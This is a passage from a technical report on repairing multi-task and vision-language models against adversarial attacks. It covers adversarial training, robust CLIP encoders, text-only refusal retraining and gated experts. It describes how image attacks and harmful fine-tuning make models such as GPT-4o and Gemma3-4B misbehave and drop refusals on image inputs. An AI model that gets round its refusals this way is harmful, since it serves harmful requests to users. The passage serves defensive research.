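|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.65 | 53.36 | 105.74 | 88.51 | – |
| Segmentation | 14.67 | 6.60 | 16.70 | 19.92 | 16.53 |
| Surface normals | 20.20 | 10.61 | 25.52 | 29.26 | 14.36 |
| Depth | 16.60 | 8.41 | 14.12 | 20.31 | 13.75 |
| Summed losses | 13.21 | 6.26 | 13.16 | 16.62 | 16.07 |
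| Balanced | 13.58 | 5.97 | 12.76 | 16.64 | 15.98 |

Training against attacks on segmentation reduced the damage done by depth attacks from 105.74% to 16.70%, almost as much as training against depth attacks did. It also protected against attacks on surface normals better than training against those attacks did. Across all the attacks used in training and testing, damage that had ranged from 46.65% to 105.74% fell to between 5.97% and 29.26%.

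These figures are averages over the three tasks, so one task could remain weak even if the average is good. However, if an attack worsens the tasks by 6.60% on average and improves none of them, no single task can be more than about 20% worse.

The percentages also compare each network with its own clean performance, which adversarial training had already lowered. The network trained on balanced attacks was 16% worse on clean images and lost another 17% under the balanced attack, leaving it roughly a third worse than the original network was on clean images. That is still much better than the original network, which lost 89%.

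Adversarial training reduced clean performance most on segmentation, by 23% to 32%, compared with 12% to 16% on depth and 4% to 6% on surface normals. Training the network only against attacks on depth reduced clean performance by 23% on segmentation and 15% on depth. Adversarial training of a separate depth network would not have affected segmentation.

A version of the repair that used FGSM instead of PGD in training needed less compute and lowered performance on clean images by only 3.6% to 5.5%. It reduced the damage done by a balanced FGSM attack from 39.40% to between 8.83% and 17.09%. But FGSM is a weak attack, and the results don't show whether these networks would withstand PGD.

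The PGD results need a similar check, because Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired networks with the same kind of attack they had used in training and report no results for the stronger APGD. On the unrepaired network, a depth attack caused 133.54% damage with APGD, compared with 105.74% with PGD. The task weights that Ghamizi and colleagues tried also seemed to protect against PGD, but that benefit disappeared under APGD. Adversarial training has a much better record than task weights, so its protection is unlikely to disappear completely, but the remaining damage is probably larger than the table shows.

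A simple example shows why protecting one task might partly protect some others but not all. Suppose an encoder produces two features, and an attacker can shift each by up to 1. Segmentation uses only the first feature, depth uses the sum of the two, and a third task uses only the second. Now suppose training against attacks on segmentation reduces the possible shift in the first feature to 0.1 but doesn't change the second. The largest shift the attacker can cause falls from 1 to 0.1 for segmentation and from 2 to 1.1 for depth, but stays at 1 for the third task.

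The overlap between tasks that lets an attack spread should therefore let a repair spread too. Zhang and colleagues' three tasks overlap a good deal in the fully shared network, which may be why training against any one attack helped so much. Their training also updated the whole network, including the task heads, so it doesn't show how much repairing the encoder alone would help.

### What theory guarantees for a new task

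A developer who repairs an encoder would like the repair to protect future tasks too. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a two-stage method. The first stage trains a shared encoder together with a separate head for each of t source tasks, using adversarial examples. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a new head for the new task, also on adversarial examples.

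The guarantee limits the excess risk, which is how much higher the average loss under attack is than that of the best predictor the method could have learned. For losses that can't change abruptly, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

√( d·C(F)/n + d·C(H)/(n·t) ) + √( k·C(F)/m ).

Here n is the number of examples for each source task, and m is the number for the new task. The encoder turns an input of d values into k features. C(H) measures how complex the possible encoders are, and C(F) does the same for the heads.

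The encoder is by far the more complex part, so C(H) is much larger than C(F). The formula divides C(H) by n·t, the total number of examples from all the source tasks. Going from 10 source tasks to 40 cuts that term to a quarter. The new task needs only enough data for its own simple head, so the method suits tasks with few labelled examples. If some predictor could solve every task perfectly even under attack, a second theorem gives a limit that shrinks faster as the data grow.

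The result rests on several assumptions:

- All the tasks must have the same distribution of inputs. Different questions about the same kind of indoor photograph would qualify, but scans from a new hospital might not.
- One ideal encoder must suit every task, with only the heads differing.
- The source tasks must be diverse enough to reveal any weakness in the encoder that would matter for the new task.
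- The encoder and heads must respond smoothly to changes in their inputs, and the attacker must stay within the set of attacks used in training.

Watkins and colleagues state the diversity assumption as an inequality. An encoder's shortfall on the new task, relative to the ideal encoder, must be at most its average shortfall on the source tasks divided by ν, plus a constant c. For example, with ν = 0.5 and c = 0.02, an average shortfall of 0.05 on the source tasks allows a shortfall of up to 0.12 on the new one. In the two-feature example above, if every source task uses only the first feature, no useful values of ν and c exist for a task that uses only the second. A developer can't easily check this condition in advance because it refers to an ideal encoder that nobody has.

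The risk can also be large even when the excess risk is small. If the best available predictor fails on 40% of attacked images, the theorem guarantees only that the learned predictor's failure rate will be little higher than 40%.

*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) gives a theoretical analysis of linear features in which a predictor is trained adversarially for each source task. Each predictor may do badly on its own task, but the features extracted from all of them together can give a lower excess risk on a new task than features from ordinary training. This happens when the source tasks are diverse and vary in difficulty, because adversarial training then concentrates on the tasks that are easy to classify and learns the shared features faster. The result suggests that a developer who judged the repair only by accuracy on the source tasks could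 miss an improvement in the shared encoder.

### Replacing the image encoder

Many vision-language models allow a more direct repair because they use a ready-made image encoder. The open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect the original CLIP encoder to a language model without changing the encoder's weights. A developer can therefore take the encoder out, train it adversarially and put it back, leaving the language model unchanged.

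*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces a method for this called FARE, which needs no labels. It looks for the change δ, within the budget, that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the features that the original encoder gave the unaltered image:

the largest distance, over all permitted δ, between φ(x + δ) and φ₀(x),

where φ is the new encoder, φ₀ is the original and x is the image. Training then adjusts φ to make this distance smaller. The unaltered image counts as a permitted change of zero, so the same training also keeps the features of clean images close to what the language model expects.

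If no attack can move any image's features by more than a distance r in any direction, the output of a linear head with weights w can change by at most r times the length of w, whatever its task. Training against attacks on one task gives weaker protection, because it may leave features that the task doesn't use exposed. The limit doesn't carry over exactly to a language model, which is not a linear head and can amplify a small change in features.

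An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify attacked images correctly, using ImageNet's labels and CLIP's text features. This training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping details that a caption may need but the classes don't require, such as the number of objects in a picture. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes overfitting as a problem with TeCoA, which FARE reduces by not relying on the text encoder. The paper proposes a third method, which guides the training with higher-quality text.

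*Robust CLIP* compares the original encoder with the TeCoA and FARE versions in LLaVA, on several vision-language tasks and on classification. It reports that LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 withstood an attack and still produced high-quality output. FARE used no captions or questions in training, so this result suggests that repairing one shared part can protect tasks that were not part of the repair's training.

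The perturbation budget used in training limits what the repair covers, however. Lin and colleagues' attacks on Florence-2 rarely changed captions at 4/255 but usually did at 16/255, so training at 4/255 does not guarantee protection against the attacks that were most effective in those tests. Nor does it address a coloured patch or a written label stuck on an apple, which change a few pixels by a large amount. An adaptive attacker could also choose the image by following gradients through the new encoder and the language model together. A fair test therefore has to rebuild the attack after the replacement, because images built to fool the original encoder would make the repair look better than it is.

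### Restoring refusals with text alone

Making an image encoder robust doesn't train the model to refuse a harmful request that it has understood correctly. Text is much easier to collect than matched images and recordings, so a developer might hope to retrain refusals on text and have them carry over to other kinds of input.

How far repairs carry over from one kind of input to another should again depend on how much the features overlap. Suppose a typed request produces the features (1, 0) and a photograph of the same request produces (0.6, 0.8). If training on the typed version raises the model's tendency to refuse it by 1, through the first feature only, the tendency to refuse the photograph rises by 0.6. If the photograph instead produced (0, 1), the same training would not change the model's tendency to refuse it.

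Wang and colleagues repaired most of GPT-4o's misbehaviour with a few text examples on an unrelated subject, so within text, a repair can spread well beyond its own topic. But Show-o2, the unified model that stayed safest on harmful written requests, scored about 20 points lower on safety across the five text-output tasks, most of which involved images. The gap may come partly from differences in the requests, but it suggests that refusals learned from text only partly carry over to tasks with images.

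The Gemma3-4B experiments suggest one case where text-only repair could fail completely. After the smallest fine-tuning on harmful images, the model misbehaved on questions with images but hardly at all on questions without them. Text-only training would therefore have few mistakes to correct, so it would produce only small gradients and might leave the fault in place.

None of these experiments directly tests text-only repair. Such a test would retrain a damaged multimodal model on written refusals, then present the same harmful requests as text, photographs and speech. It would also need harmless requests in each format, because otherwise a model that refuses every photograph would appear repaired.

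### Separate experts behind a gate

Developers could instead avoid sharing most of the weights. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, study a system of language models that each learn one kind of data and then stay fixed. A small network, the gate, decides how much weight each of these experts gets for a given text x:

π(x) = g(x, 1)·π₁(x) + g(x, 2)·π₂(x) + … + g(x, p)·π_p(x),

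where π_k(x) is the probability that expert k gives the text and the weights g add up to 1. A developer can replace one expert and retrain only the gate, so the other experts can't forget what they learned. "Robust" in this work means that the system performs well on any mixture of the original datasets. It does not mean resistance to attacks.

The largest experiment compared a gated system with a single model of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all the data. The gated system had three experts with about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained on different kinds of text, and a gate with 2.5 million. Its average loss per token was 4.734, compared with 4.829 for the single model, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 10% higher, on a geometric average. A gated system with only about 20 million parameters in total had scored 4.994. If the test data were comparable, increasing the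 size more than 200-fold reduced the loss surprisingly little, so the large models may have been far from fully trained.

Cortes and colleagues also argue mathematically that separation has an advantage when datasets differ greatly. Any model's average gap from the datasets equals its gap from the combined data plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the datasets differ. A single model therefore can't reduce the average gap below that divergence, even if it fits the combined data perfectly.

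But the gated system as a whole is also a single probability distribution, so the same limit applies to it. If two datasets are equally common and share no text, it must also divide its total probability between them. Cortes and colleagues' guarantee for the gate concerns its gap from the combined data, and a perfect single model would have a gap of zero. The formula doesn't show that separation is better. The case for separation rests on the experiments and on the plausible idea that conflicting gradients make a single network harder to train.

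Separation also has drawbacks. The gate in this system needs the complete text to set the weights, so it can't directly generate text one token at a time. With p experts, exact sampling takes about p attempts for each accepted text, and every attempt uses all the experts. To avoid this, Cortes and colleagues trained a second gate that uses only the preceding tokens. On a synthetic test with two experts, it performed almost as well as the first. It still combines the predictions of all the experts, except any it gives zero weight.

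In Zhang and colleagues' designs for vision networks, three separate networks had three times as many parameters as the shared one. A developer would also have to repair each network separately. Mao and colleagues note that generating adversarial examples slows training several-fold, and that slowdown would apply to every network. However, each task would lose only the accuracy that its own repair required.

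The gate is still a shared part. An attacker who makes it send a medical question to an expert on computer code could spoil the answer without finding a fault in either expert. Experts adapted from the same public model could also have the same weakness. Cortes and colleagues did not test attacks, so their experiments don't show whether a gate would be easier to defend than a shared encoder. The gate is much smaller, so adversarial training should at least take less compute.
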